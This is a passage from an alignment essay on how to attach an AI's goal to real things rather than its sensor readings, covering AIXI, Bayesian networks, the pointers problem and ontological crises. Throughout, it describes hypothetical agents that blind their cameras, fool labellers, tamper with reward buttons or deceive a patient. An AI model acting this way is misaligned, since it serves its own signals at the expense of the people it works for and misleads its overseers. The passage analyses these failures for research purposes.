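The other complication is that some programs make predictions for a while and then run forever without producing anything more. No algorithm can identify and remove all of these programs, so the probabilities AIXI gives to its possible next observations may add up to less than 1. For example, it might give 0.5 to a green light and 0.3 to a red one, leaving 0.2 unassigned.

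The missing 0.2 is usually interpreted as the probability that the agent dies, which requires the designer to assign utilities to histories that end. Wyeth and Hutter propose treating it as ignorance instead. The agent then considers every way of dividing the 0.2 between the two lights and uses the one with the lowest expected utility. Suppose green is worth 10, red is worth 4 and death is worth 0. Under the death interpretation, the agent's expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.3 × 4 = 6.2. Under the ignorance interpretation, the worst case gives the whole 0.2 to red, so the expected utility is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 4 = 7.

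The choice of interpretation can change what the agent does. In one of Wyeth and Hutter's examples, the agent picks 1 or 2 at every step and receives that number as its reward, multiplied by 2^(−t) at step t. Each time it picks 2, the interaction has a 1/2 chance of stopping before the reward arrives. Always picking 1 is worth 1. If stopping is interpreted as death, always picking 2 has an expected value of only 2/3. If stopping is interpreted as ignorance, the agent assumes the worst case, which is a reward of 1 at every step from then on, because the environment has no smaller reward. Always picking 2 is then worth 4/3, so the agent should pick 2.

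The two interpretations agree when rewards are never negative and can be 0, since the worst future then adds nothing, just as death does. Wyeth and Hutter also prove that if a program can approximate a continuous utility function from below, then a program can approximate the expected utility from below under the ignorance interpretation. This can fail under the death interpretation, for instance when rewards can be negative. They know of no strong argument that the missing probability is a chance of death, but they say that ignorance doesn't by itself justify assuming the worst.

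These results show that AIXI can pursue a very wide range of goals, but not how to write down a particular one. In *AIXI with general utility functions*, a note on the paper, Wyeth says the paper does not try to construct a utility function that is both safe and useful, and doubts that doing so would be easy.

### Can a history express a goal about unseen things?

Suppose the agent guards a diamond in a locked vault, and a thief replaces the diamond with glass without changing anything the agent ever observes. The history is the same with or without the theft, so every utility function on histories gives both cases the same score. In this strict sense, such a function can't make the agent care about the diamond itself.

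A utility function on histories can, however, include the agent's best estimate of something it can't see. The princess essay proves a lemma that makes this precise. Suppose that for every program q there is a number D(q, h), the amount of diamond that exists if q is the true environment and h has happened. The designer can then define

u(h) = Σ P(q | h) · D(q, h),

where the sum runs over the programs and P(q | h) is the probability of q after the history h. In the vault example, if programs in which the diamond is still there have a total probability of 0.8, the history scores 0.8 diamonds. An agent that maximises the expected value of u makes exactly the same choices as one that maximises the expected amount of diamond, because averaging the estimates over histories gives the overall average.

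An agent with this goal would gain nothing by putting a screen in front of its camera. Its history would include the action of putting the screen there, and the programs that fit that history would mostly contain a screen and no new diamonds. So a goal about unseen diamonds can be written as a utility function on histories. But to write the function, the designer needs D, the rule for counting diamonds, for every program, and Arbital found that this rule is missing. The conversion also makes the function harder to compute, because P(q | h) involves dividing by the total probability of the history, which no program can calculate exactly.

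The princess essay also proves that an agent with a well-specified utility function won't build a delusion box. The proof assumes that the designers have identified the environments in which a given action builds one, and have given that action a utility of zero there. The essay's title refers to a case where the designers haven't done this kind of work. They give high scores to a sequence of actions they think of as rescuing a damsel in distress, and the agent finds it much easier to rescue a princess in Super Mario.

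Alex Mennen's *A utility maximizing varient of AIXI* (2012) defines utility directly on programs and actions instead of histories. Mennen argues that such an agent would have no reason to deceive itself, because the program and the actions together determine everything that happens. The utility function only has to compute what happens in the program and how desirable it is. For diamonds, though, computing desirability would again require a way to count them.

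Even a perfect counting rule might not be enough. A reader of the princess essay points out that AIXI selects programs for how well they predict its senses, not for whether they get the utilities right. If the true environment is too complex to be among the hypotheses, the utility function can only be applied to approximations of it, which could predict camera images very well and still be wrong about diamonds. *Embedded Agency* makes the same point in general terms. Even if no program in AIXI's mixture is true, its predictions are guaranteed to be nearly as good, in total, as those of any computable predictor, but this guarantee does not cover its estimates of latent variables.

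A similar problem arises even when the true program is among the hypotheses. Two programs might make identical predictions for every sequence of actions and still differ on whether there is a diamond in some sealed place. If one is 100 bits long and the other is 101, AIXI will always assign the shorter one twice the probability, because no observation can distinguish them. Its estimate of the amount of diamond will then depend partly on the programming language, which determines the programs' lengths.

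### Scanning the programs for diamonds

The remaining option is to search inside the programs. *Model-based Utility Functions* (Hibbard, 2012) proposes defining utility in two steps. The agent first infers a model of its environment, then computes utility from that model. Because the agent learns the model, the designer can't refer to its parts in advance and has to write a specification that the agent can match to structures in whatever model it learns.

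Latent-diamond AIXI is a thought experiment that applies this idea to AIXI's programs. The agent takes its 50 most probable hypotheses, searches the working memory of each for an atomic representation of diamonds, and sets its utility to the amount of atomic diamond it finds. If the search works, its goal is about something other than its camera images.

The search can match the wrong things. A natural specification would look for items that are each joined to four items of the same kind, as carbon atoms are in diamond. But in a stored image, every pixel away from the edge has four immediate neighbours, so the agent might count each one as a diamond atom. The designer could exclude flat grids by requiring the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms in diamond. The search might still count the diamonds in a simulated person's daydream, if the program modelled the daydream in enough detail.

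A stricter specification is more likely to miss real diamonds. A program might store a ring as "gold band, one-carat diamond" without representing any atoms, and the search would find nothing. The problem is larger if the evidence leads the agent to theories of physics that don't describe the world in terms of atoms. None of its top 50 programs then contains a match, so every policy has a utility of zero and the agent has no reason to prefer making diamonds to doing nothing. The agent may be predicting better than ever and has made no mistake by its own standards, but the specification refers to a way of representing diamonds that it no longer uses.

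### Is the problem only with hand-written goals?

In the comments on Arbital's page, a critic argues that the difficulty comes from the toy problem. Diamond is so easy to define that people are tempted to write down a model of the world and say which part of it is diamond. Everyone agrees that this approach would fail for human values, and the critic thinks it would almost as clearly fail for diamonds. More serious proposals specify goals indirectly, in terms of what the agent perceives. For example, an agent that has learned from experience what "programmer" refers to can presumably use the same method to find the programmers again after it adopts a new theory of physics. The critic accepts that getting agents to care about things in the world is a real problem, but considers the diamond maximiser a strange way to approach it.

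The critic is right that the failure of a hand-written definition shows little about learned goals. But a learned goal also needs inputs, and AIXI provides only histories and the internal states of programs. Designers might label thousands of video clips "diamond" or "no diamond" and train a function to reproduce the labels. If the function takes in video, it learns what diamonds look like, and the screen in front of the camera will satisfy it. If it takes in the memory of the agent's best program, it may find the right pattern there, but the same pattern could mean something else in the next program the agent adopts. The *Ontology identification* tutorial describes a hypothetical programmer who shows an AI some graphite and a diamond and notes which parts of its model respond. The AI then revises its model to make it more efficient, and the programmer no longer knows where the concept is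 in the model.

The critic's indirect approach suits AIXI better. The designers could include the labels among the agent's observations, so that every program has to predict them along with the images. The predicted label would then mean "what the labeller will say" in every program, however the program worked internally. But as with Yudkowsky's strawberry, an agent could maximise the label by fooling the labeller. The designers could instead use the predicted verdict of experts with years to investigate. Those experts would be harder to fool, but even they could not detect the perfect theft from the vault.

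So a form of the problem remains even if no one has to define diamond. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, which proposes research on getting a predictor to report what it knows when the cameras don't show it, calls this problem "a core difficulty for alignment".

AIXI accepts any program as a hypothesis, which makes the problem as hard as possible. Arbital suggests limiting the hypotheses to a format that designers know how to search. If the hypotheses were simulations made of atoms, as in a variant called AIXI-atomic, a designer would be able to count diamonds directly, provided the world really is made of such atoms. Causal models assume less about physics, and a designer could use one to ask what caused a picture of a diamond, which has no general meaning for an arbitrary program.

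## Do named variables in a Bayesian network fix what a goal refers to?

A goal defined with a Bayesian network's "diamond" variable works only if that variable stands for diamonds, and the label doesn't guarantee that. This problem remains even though the network's variables, unlike AIXI's programs, look like beliefs a designer can name.

### Writing "the cause of the picture"

Suppose the diamond agent's network has three yes-or-no variables. D is whether the box contains a diamond, F is whether a forged display (a screen showing diamonds) stands in front of the lens, and C is whether the camera records a picture of a diamond. Arrows run from D and F to C. If the agent takes action a, the probability of any combination is

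P(D, F, C | a) = P(D | a) · P(F | a) · P(C | D, F).

The agent can run its press, which gives a 0.6 chance of a diamond in the box, or put up the display, which leaves the chance at 0.1. With the display up, the camera records a picture of a diamond with probability 0.99, whatever is in the box. Without it, the probability is 0.95 if the box holds a diamond and 0.05 if it doesn't.

| Action | Chance of a diamond | Chance of a picture |
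|---|---|---|
| Run the press | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| Put up the display | 0.10 | 0.99 |

An agent with a goal on C puts up the display, and an agent with a goal on D runs the press. The two agents can have the same network and make the same predictions.

The phrase "the cause of the picture" has a definite meaning here, because the designer can follow the arrows back from C. The network also shows how much a picture reveals about its causes. If there is no display, a picture raises the probability of a diamond from 0.1 to about 0.68. If the agent knows the display is there, the probability stays at 0.1, because the picture would appear with or without a diamond.

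This works only if the arrows point the right way. A second network could omit the display and have a single arrow from the picture to the diamond. A picture would appear with probability 0.14, and the probability of a diamond would be 0.68 with a picture and about 0.006 without one. This network gives every combination of picture and diamond the same probability as the original, so no one can ever tell which network is right by watching the box. But an agent that planned with the reversed network would expect to make a diamond more likely by pasting a picture on the lens.

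The notation do(a) means setting a variable to the value a from outside, rather than observing that it has that value. *A Unifying Perspective on Causal World Models* (Kori and Russo, 2026) points out that what usually follows an action shows its effect only if no hidden factor influences both the action and the outcome. The designer therefore needs a causal network, and the agent may have to experiment to learn one.

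### Restricting the agent to readable models

If the agent learns its own network, nobody has labelled the variables, and the designer has to work out which one is the diamond.

Arbital calls a restriction to searchable hypotheses a "transparent prior", and says the format should remain general enough to describe almost any environment. It offers the dynamic Bayesian network as an unrealistic example. Such a network repeats the same variables at every time step and has arrows from each step to the next. A richer format might describe objects, their causal relations and their categories. The hope is that the simplest accurate model in this format would already include diamonds as a category, perhaps as number 803,844 on a list the designers can read.

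The designers could find the right entry by its structure, without knowing what the model calls anything. A carbon atom in diamond has six protons, six neutrons and six electrons, and is bonded to four other carbon atoms in a tetrahedron. The designers could therefore search for things made of six each of three smaller things and joined to four similar things in that arrangement. Like the search in latent-diamond AIXI, this one could miss a diamond ring if the model didn't represent the ring's atoms.

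Another method is to label examples and have the agent look for whatever causes the labels. Arbital's *Environmental goals* describes a toy version in which an agent has to put an apricot on a plate. During training, the designers restrict its actions so that only a real apricot earns a reward. Once they lift the restriction, fake apricots and the reward button become easier ways to earn the reward, and the training data doesn't rule them out.

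In the strawberry example, the causes closest to the button fitted the labels best. In a causal network, the designers can try to exclude those causes because the person who presses the button has separate variables. Yudkowsky suggests barring the learning algorithm from using any explanation that passes through that person. But the concept of a strawberry could then become complicated enough to mean "whatever shape and shine would convince this particular person". That concept would fit the labels better than the real one and have the same fault as the excluded explanation. Limiting how complicated the concept can become might prevent this. Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data* lists as an open problem how to build an algorithm that learns a goal about the causes of its sense data and keeps to it even when it could fool its own senses.

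The designers could instead train the agent not to tamper with the reward. They would repeatedly give it new ways to cheat, mark each one as cheating with an extra signal, and later turn the signal off to see whether the agent still avoids cheating. Yudkowsky considers this easier to try but less reliable. If a stranger interfered with the button, an agent that wanted apricots would probably keep supplying them, but an agent that had only learned not to tamper might stop.

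People could inspect the model and choose which variable the goal refers to, though they might have to choose again whenever the model changed substantially. Arbital recommends that an agent with several candidates for "diamond" ask its programmers which one they meant rather than aim for a weighted mixture of them.

All these methods fail if the network simulates some other program. A dynamic Bayesian network can imitate any computer with limited memory, using one variable for each bit and arrows for each step of the computation. If that turns out to be the simplest way to predict the camera's images, the designers can read every variable but will find only facts such as "bit 37 is a 1". Each variable is a nameable belief, but none is about diamonds, so the designers again have to search an arbitrary program for whatever represents them. The risk depends on how briefly the network can describe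 the environment directly, without simulating another program.

### A goal on a variable the agent discovers

*Model-based Utility Functions* gives an example in which the agent learns the network. The environment has three yes-or-no variables, s, r and v. At each step, r takes the previous value of s, and v takes the previous value of r. The new s is "yes" if exactly one of r and v was "yes" before, except that one time in a hundred it takes the opposite value. The agent sees s and v but never r. It also has a delusion box, which lets it replace what it sees with values it chooses. The designer wants the agent to guess the current value of "the environment variable that is not observed", and the agent gets a utility of 1 for each correct guess.

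The agent can work out that r exists. Its observations usually repeat every seven steps, but two yes-or-no variables have only four combinations, so something else must encode the position in the cycle. Hibbard used a program to test 1,458 candidate sets of rules of the shortest possible kind and found only one that fits, apart from a trivial reordering. Once the agent has learned these rules, it can guess r correctly every time, because r is always the previous value of s. If it used the delusion box, it would miss the random changes in s and only half its guesses would be right in the long run, so it leaves the box alone.

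This protection depends on the environment being partly random. Hibbard notes that an agent with an accurate model of a fully predictable environment would not need to observe anything further.

The designer's description also has to match exactly one variable in the learned network. It would match nothing if the agent observed every variable, and it would be ambiguous if two were hidden. Hibbard expects designers to know enough about the physical world to write descriptions that match, such as John Smith's name, address and photographs for a goal about his health. He assumes that recognition software can do the matching.

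Even after a successful match, the utility function refers to r in the agent's model, not r in the environment. The two correspond in this example because the agent has learned the right network, but we have no such assurance for health or happiness.

### The pointers problem

In *The Pointers Problem*, the alignment researcher John Wentworth considers what happens when the model belongs to a human and an AI is trying to help. He simplifies the human to an agent with a causal network who chooses the action a with the highest expected utility,

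E[u(X) | observations, do(a)].

X stands for all the variables in the human's model, most of which are latent. The pointers problem is to say which things in the world, or in the AI's model, correspond to the variables that u depends on, and what it means for them to correspond.

The difficulty is that people care about the true values of these variables, not their own estimates. Suppose someone pays to put their name on a plaque on a spacecraft that will leave the solar system. If a technician removes the plaque just before launch, the customer doesn't get what they wanted, even if they never find out.

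An AI that learns values from people's judgements can easily learn to satisfy their estimates of what is good, rather than their actual values. Wentworth imagines an AI that shows someone pictures of possible worlds and asks which they prefer. One world has a genocide in an obscure country, but the pictures don't show it, so the person ranks that world as highly as a peaceful one. When a news photograph shows mass graves, they rank that world low. The AI concludes that mass graves are bad when they appear in the news, so it prefers worlds where killings go unreported.

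Asking the person to rank the AI's possible actions would help only if the person could predict their consequences. Some actions might not even fit into the person's world model, just as genetic engineering wouldn't have fitted into anyone's in ancient times.

People also value the happiness of strangers they will never meet. Suppose a person's utility is a sum of separate terms, one for each human being, and a decision affects only one of those people. The decision-maker can then compare the options by looking at that one term. This explains how someone can care about the whole world without thinking about most of it. It also means that we can't learn from someone's choices how much they value the people those choices don't affect.

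The princess essay's lemma similarly implies that an auditor can't tell from behaviour alone whether someone wants other people to be happy or wants the best estimate of their happiness to be high. Both goals lead to the same choices.

In Wentworth's example of ghosts, the human's variable has no counterpart. This may not matter much to someone who occasionally lights incense for ghosts. They can learn that there aren't any and keep all their other values, and they may even keep lighting incense because they like the smell or because their neighbours do it. It matters more if someone's whole reason for being honest and working hard is to please the ghosts of their ancestors. On learning that there are no ghosts, they might not know how to live, and might not trust their own first reaction. An AI that correctly predicted that reaction and treated it as their true values would be mistaken.

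One objection is that a capable AI will understand English, so people can identify what they value by describing it. However, an AI could understand exactly what people mean by happiness and still not care about it. The designer needs a way to connect the AI's concept to its goal, and the method depends on the AI. An obedient one might need only a sentence, another might need labelled examples, and a third might need someone to alter the right part of its network. In each case, the sentence, examples or alteration must pick out happiness and not, say, smiling. This shared difficulty is narrower than the whole alignment problem, although critics conclude that the pointers problem is just that problem under another name.

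### Same readings, different diamonds

Two networks can also have variables with the same label that refer to different things, even when both networks predict every observation equally well. Suppose two agents examine the same large collection of boxes with a camera and a scale. Each device gives a "yes" if the box seems to contain a diamond and a "no" otherwise. Both agents learn a network with a latent variable labelled "diamond", which is true of half the boxes and has arrows to the two readings.

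| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| How often the camera is right | 90% | 70% |
| How often the scale is right | 70% | 90% |
| Probability that both say yes | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Probability that only the camera says yes | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Probability that only the scale says yes | 0.17 | 0.17 |
| Probability that neither says yes | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Chance of a "diamond" if only the camera says yes | 0.79 | 0.21 |

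In network A, for example, the probability that both sensors read yes is 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.33. Every pair of readings has the same probability in both networks, so readings from more boxes wouldn't show which network is right. But suppose only the camera reads yes for one box, only the scale reads yes for another, and each agent may open just one. The agent with network A opens the first box and the agent with network B opens the second, although both are looking for a "diamond".

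A third network predicts the same readings without any diamond variable, using a single arrow from the camera to the scale. The camera reads "yes" half the time, and the scale's reading matches the camera's 66% of the time. A designer would find nothing in this network to attach the goal to.

More sensors can narrow the possibilities. Suppose a heat probe agrees with the camera 74% of the time and with the scale 62% of the time, and the three devices' errors are independent. Network A fits if the probe is right 80% of the time. Network B can't fit, because its camera is right only 70% of the time and so can't agree with the probe more than 70% of the time.

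However, the readings still fit a mirror image of network A, in which every device is usually wrong and the latent variable is true when there is no diamond. The readings also don't rule out some other object that tends to look right, weigh the right amount and conduct heat well. The Alignment Research Center's *Finding gliders in the game of life* works through a simple case of searching for the hidden structure behind sensor readings, using gliders, which are small patterns that travel across a grid of cells. The idea is that the same approach could find a strawberry in a model based on quantum field theory.

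As the sensors illustrate, accurate prediction doesn't ensure that a model's latent state matches the real one (*Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations*, 2026). Zhang, Chen and Chen (2025) explain why in *When do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* One can convert the true latent variables into independent ones that each follow a standard bell curve, rotate them so that each new variable is a mixture of the old ones, and then reverse the conversion. The resulting variables have the same distribution as the true ones and account for the data equally well.

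Recovering the true variables requires further assumptions. Zhang and colleagues assume that the learner prefers simple functions and has many tasks to solve. They prove that, for a single task, representing the latent variables separately never gives a simpler solution than mapping the data directly to the answer. With enough tasks, a shared representation can be simpler overall than a separate solution for each, and under some further conditions the learner recovers the true variables.

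In *DSReg*, Zheng, Klindt and colleagues (2026) use each variable's effects on the observations to recover the true variables. In their example, a robot has to slide a cup to the left without moving a knife beside it. If each of its learned variables is a mixture of the cup's position and the knife's, it can't change one variable without moving both objects. If the cup's position affects three pixels in the robot's camera image and the knife's affects two others, the true variables have five links to the image, whereas two mixtures have ten, since each affects all five pixels. Zheng and colleagues prove that choosing the variables with the fewest links recovers the true ones, provided that the learned state is already correct up to a rotation, no two variables affect exactly the same observations, and no effects happen to cancel out.

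Even this guarantee does not determine the variables' order, signs or names. In an example from Kori and Russo, one model of a table represents the red block in its first slot and the blue block in its second, and another does the reverse. If everything else is relabelled to match, both models lead to the same predictions and decisions. But if a designer wrote the goal "move the block in slot 1", it would refer to the red block in the first model and the blue block in the second.

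Some goals don't require the robot to have separable beliefs about the cup and the knife. Rotation doesn't change distances, so the robot can bring the whole table as close as possible to a target arrangement even if its variables mix the two objects' positions. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (2026) makes the general point that any cost function unchanged by rotation carries over directly from the world to the learned state. But the goal "move the cup and leave the knife alone" does require a way to tell their positions apart.

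A designer who owns some real diamonds can find out whether network A or network B is right without a third sensor. In a hundred trials with a real diamond in the box, the camera will report a diamond about 90 times if network A is right and about 70 times if network B is. The designer's knowledge of which stones are real fixes the reference, and the variable's label adds nothing. Nobody has a comparable set of cases known to be happiness. People can observe smiles and listen to what others tell them, but these sources are more like extra sensors.

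### Helping someone who uses different variables

Psychologists disagree about whether depression exists as a latent variable. *Problematic assumptions have slowed down depression research* describes the common assumption that depression causes its symptoms, as a measles infection causes the symptoms of measles. The alternative is that the symptoms cause one another. For instance, insomnia might lead to fatigue, and fatigue to poor concentration. *Exploratory graph analysis* cites work by van der Maas and colleagues showing that a network in which every variable is linked to every other can produce the same data as a model with a single underlying factor.

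Suppose a person wants an AI to cure their depression, and the AI's more accurate model contains only interacting symptoms. If the AI adopts the person's model, it will make worse predictions and may choose worse treatments. If it aims to make the person believe they are cured, it can succeed by deceiving them. It could look for the closest translation of "depression" into its own variables, but that translation might still be bad. Wentworth later proposed natural latents, variables that different minds should have in common, as a way to make translation reliable.

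Another proposal is that the AI should use whichever model the person would expect to track depression best. A patient may similarly trust an outstanding psychiatrist to judge how depressed they are better than they can themselves, without understanding the psychiatrist's theory. The AI's estimates should track the patient's true condition rather than the patient's own estimate, since the AI could make the patient's estimate match its own by misleading them. This proposal doesn't need a shared variable, but it relies on the patient's judgement of whose estimates to trust, which a persuasive AI could also manipulate.

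A review published with *The Pointers Problem* suggests treating the human as someone who is still learning. The person's values are defined in a rough model that leaves most details open, and every detailed hypothesis needs a rule for translating its states into that model. A hypothesis about interacting symptoms, for example, would need a rule for which combinations count as depression. The utility function then applies to every hypothesis, including ones the person has never thought of. However, the rough model can never change, and the reviewer does not settle what the agent could learn when two hypotheses fit all the observations but differ on the latent variables.

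Many goals also depend on whose they are. Alice wants good food in her own stomach. A robot that copied her variable "food in my stomach" into its own network would have a goal about a stomach it doesn't have. To help her, it has to translate the goal into one about Alice's stomach and choose different actions from hers, such as cooking a meal and not eating it. Physicists have exact rules for converting a position or a speed between observers' points of view, but nobody has worked out comparable rules for goals. Food is an easy case, because the robot only has to know whose stomach is meant. If Alice wants to live among beautiful things, the robot also needs to represent how things look to her, which depends on the details of her mind. Even two people with identical networks can want incompatible things. If Alice and Bob both have the goal "I get the last meal", Alice's goal refers to her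 getting it and Bob's refers to him getting it, so only one of the goals can be met.

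## What happens to a goal when the agent replaces its model?

Even if a designer finds the right variable in an agent's model and attaches the goal to it, the agent may later replace that model with a better one. The goal then refers to something the agent no longer uses to describe the world. Peter de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls this an ontological crisis and points out that the agent can't plan until it resolves the crisis. Starting with nameable beliefs doesn't prevent this, as AIXI-atomic shows.

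### Atoms in a quantum universe

AIXI-atomic is Arbital's variant of AIXI-tl in which every hypothesis is a simulated universe of classical atoms, with no nuclei or quantum effects. Each atom has a record with its element number (6 for carbon) and a list of the atoms it bonds to. The designer can read every record, so each one is a nameable belief. The utility function counts the records with element number 6 whose lists contain exactly four other atoms with that number.

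Arbital also gives the agent a rule that converts simulated light striking a simulated webcam into predicted camera data. The agent otherwise learns as AIXI does, but it takes the action that leads to the most diamond on average across the atomic universes it considers.

This agent might well make diamonds in a universe of classical atoms, but in ours it will eventually see the results of a quantum experiment, which ordinary classical physics can't explain. It can't conclude that the world is quantum, because none of its hypotheses describes a quantum universe. The simplest hypothesis left is that an enormous computer made of classical atoms is simulating quantum physics and feeding the results to the webcam. On this hypothesis, a diamond ring in the laboratory is only data in the computer's memory, so the utility function doesn't count it. The agent will therefore try to increase the amount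 of diamond in the universe outside the computer. According to Arbital, it isn't obvious what the agent would do to achieve this.

Adding quantum universes to the agent's hypotheses would not be enough. Suppose the agent gives them a probability of 0.999, but they contain no atom records, so the utility function always returns zero for them. The remaining 0.001 goes to the universe with the giant computer. If one action would produce 10 diamond atoms in that universe and another would produce 3, their expected utilities are 0.01 and 0.003. The agent picks the first action, just as it would if it were certain that the giant computer existed.

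A sensible agent would decide that carbon atoms had always been atoms whose nuclei have six protons, and would count those atoms instead. Arbital called this utility rebinding and had no candidate formula for it. Designers today could write the goal in terms of quantum fields, but physicists have known about those for only about a century, and something else may underlie them.

### Translating a utility function

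De Blanc proposes a formula for a restricted class of models. His agent starts with a model O₀ that its programmers understand, and they assign a utility to each state in the model. The agent then adopts a more accurate model O₁. Each model has a finite number of hidden states. A table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from one state to another after action x, and a table A gives the probability of each sensor reading in each state.

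A map φ assigns each new state a probability distribution over the old states. The utility of a new state is then the average of the old utilities, weighted by these probabilities. A second map goes from the old states to the new ones. De Blanc writes it as φ⁻¹, although it may not be an exact inverse.

With good maps, each model can stand in for the other. To predict an action's result in the new model, one can translate the current state into the old model, apply the action there and translate the result back. The answer should be close to the new model's own prediction. The maps should also make the two models agree about sensor readings. De Blanc therefore chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to minimise

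Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹).

D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, summed over all the states. It measures how badly one set of probabilities approximates another. It is zero for a perfect match and grows as the approximation gives less probability to what happens. The formula in de Blanc's paper has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, but he describes the version above in the text, and the tables' dimensions match only in that version.

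In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four cells. It can move left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or at neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then learns that the corridor has five cells. A computer search found this map:

| New cell | Corresponding old cell | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 (probability 0.503) or 3 (0.496) | 0 |
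| 4 | 3 | 0 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 |

The agent should still go to the right end, as most people would expect. But the map isn't perfect. Moving right from the new cell 3 always leads to cell 4, while the prediction that goes through the old model gives cell 4 a probability of only 0.36, with 0.50 for cell 5 and 0.14 for staying in cell 3. This one error adds about 1.02 to the total. The result is the best of ten runs of a search that improved the maps by small steps from random starting points. The search found several local optima, which are maps that no small step could improve.

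If the original goal had been to stand in the second cell, the same map would have given the new middle cell a value of 0.503. That value comes entirely from how well the two models predict each other, not from anyone's choice.

The method doesn't require separable beliefs. It maps whole states to whole states, so the programmers only have to identify the event the goal is about in the old model, and nobody has to be able to read the new one. But a model with 30 yes-or-no variables has about a billion states, and a map between two such models would have about 10¹⁸ entries. De Blanc admits that the method is ad hoc, covers only finite models and is intractable for large ones. He leaves open how to handle continuous models, new sensors and efficient mappings between large structured models. A map that translated one variable at a time could be far smaller, which is a practical reason to want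 separable beliefs in both models.

The map also can't distinguish between states that behave identically, because it depends on the structure of the models, not their labels. If both models include the vault from the earlier example, a map that swaps the diamond state with the glass copy state scores the same as one that doesn't, so the agent could end up with the goal of guarding the glass.

### Models with several levels of detail

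A one-carat diamond contains about 10²² atoms, so no realistic agent could represent each one. According to Arbital, such an agent would probably have a multi-level map, which describes the same things at different levels of detail. It would think about wings when designing an aeroplane, atoms when doing chemistry and nuclei when doing nuclear engineering. It would know that a wing consists of atoms without representing them individually.

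Goals about people or chairs belong to the upper levels of a multi-level world model. *Embedded Agency* suggests that everything humans value exists only in high-level models. It also notes that a conflict between levels may be harmless, since high-level models are approximations, or may mean that one level needs revision.

According to Arbital, an agent like this would probably find more efficient ways to represent diamonds long before it learned anything new about their physical basis. That change alone would cause an ontological crisis. If the agent replaced its lists of atoms with the size and shape of each crystal, a utility function that counts 6s would return zero.

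According to Arbital, there was no known proposal at the time for how to do probability theory with multi-level maps, even given infinite computing power. It suggested starting with two levels, perhaps for a half adder, a circuit that adds two binary digits. The upper level could describe the sum and the lower level the logic gates. The agent would have to be able to leave much of the lower level blank. If most updates left certain levels intact, programmers might be able to keep a goal attached to one of those levels while the agent revised the others. This would require beliefs to be separable between levels, but not within a level.

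### When translation is a value judgement

Some translations are fairly simple. In the philosophy thesis *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, Pärnpuu (2016) argues that ontology identification is several problems of different difficulty. The easiest cases have a bridge law, a rule that connects a term in the old theory to one in the new. For example, a bridge law identifies heat with the disordered motion of particles. Pain is harder to translate, because quite different physical states may produce it in a human and in a chimpanzee.

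Even the simple cases involve a choice. Arbital's *Rescuing the utility function* imagines people who value warmth for its own sake and then learn that it consists of moving particles. They could go on valuing it, or they could decide that real warmth never existed and stop caring. Both responses are consistent, so they can't choose between them on grounds of consistency alone. The essay recommends keeping the value by default, but accepts that this wouldn't persuade anyone who had already given it up. The choice is harder if they had always regarded the heat of a fire and the heat of a chili pepper as the same valuable thing, and then learn that the two are different. They could value both, or they could change their minds about one.

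Discovering the parts of a thing can also reveal borderline cases. Carbon-14 forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon-12 but has two more neutrons. An agent that only knew about atoms never had to decide whether carbon-14 counted as carbon. The search in the previous section, for things made of six each of three kinds of particle, would exclude it, along with carbon-13, which makes up about 1% of natural carbon. Whoever wrote that search would have narrowed the goal, perhaps without noticing.

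Arbital compares this with the question of whether a chimpanzee is a person. Chimpanzees have empathy and can plan, but they have a smaller frontal cortex than humans and don't use recursive language. People can agree on these facts and still disagree about how much chimpanzees matter. A designer who redefines "person" in terms of brain regions and abilities has to decide whether chimpanzees qualify. A map like de Blanc's might give a chimpanzee some fraction of a person's value, but the fraction would depend on how well two models matched, which isn't why anyone cares about persons.

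The agent could ask its programmers about such cases, but it would first have to find the programmers. If its goal describes programmers as things made of carbon atoms and its new model contains only quantum fields, it has the same problem with "programmer" as with "diamond". Arbital suggests separating the formal problem, such as how to redefine carbon if carbon had only one isotope, from the problem of deciding borderline cases.

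### When people's concepts run out

People can only decide these cases if they understand them. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer argues that an AI far more intelligent than humans would have options that human concepts barely fit. Nobody can give an example of an option that humans couldn't imagine, so he instead describes humans who serve ants and are guided by the ants' concepts.

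In one of his stories, the humans build bridges for the ants and kill anteaters, but they never study disease, and whole colonies die. In another, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they farm anteaters and release them next to the colonies. The ants couldn't have forbidden this, because they have no concept of a farm. In a third, the humans may take only actions that ants can recognise, so they can lead infected ants away from a colony but can't use an antifungal.

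Other stories give the humans more freedom. In one, the ant hill is a sacred concept that nobody may alter, and the humans spread through the galaxy to protect ants that can never leave Earth. In the last story, a council tries to work out what the ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides to send some ants into space at close to the speed of light, so they can watch other colonies develop at high speed. Conitzer doubts that the question has an answer, because ants that understood such things would have to be very different from actual ants.

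The antifungal is a less serious problem than space travel. If the ants could have given the humans the goal "keep the colony alive", they wouldn't have needed a concept of antifungals, because a goal about outcomes doesn't have to mention methods. But the ants' concepts don't determine whether a life in space would be good for them. So the concepts a designer can name can guide an agent that uses unfamiliar methods, but may fail when the outcomes are unfamiliar.

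Conitzer acknowledges that future AI may not be as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, in which case people could still contribute usefully to decisions. But he suspects that some important things are beyond human understanding, and mentions that after a century people still lack a good intuitive grasp of quantum physics. Physicists can nevertheless state and use the theory, which is much more than an ant can do with the idea of a farm.

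### A goal about computations

Another approach is to define the goal in terms that don't depend on physics. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel developed a theory that does this, infra-Bayesian physicalism, which Kosoy explains to Filan in the interview *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy*. The agent's goal depends on which computations the universe runs and what they output. A program's output is a mathematical fact, so it stays the same whether the universe turns out to consist of atoms, quarks or something else.

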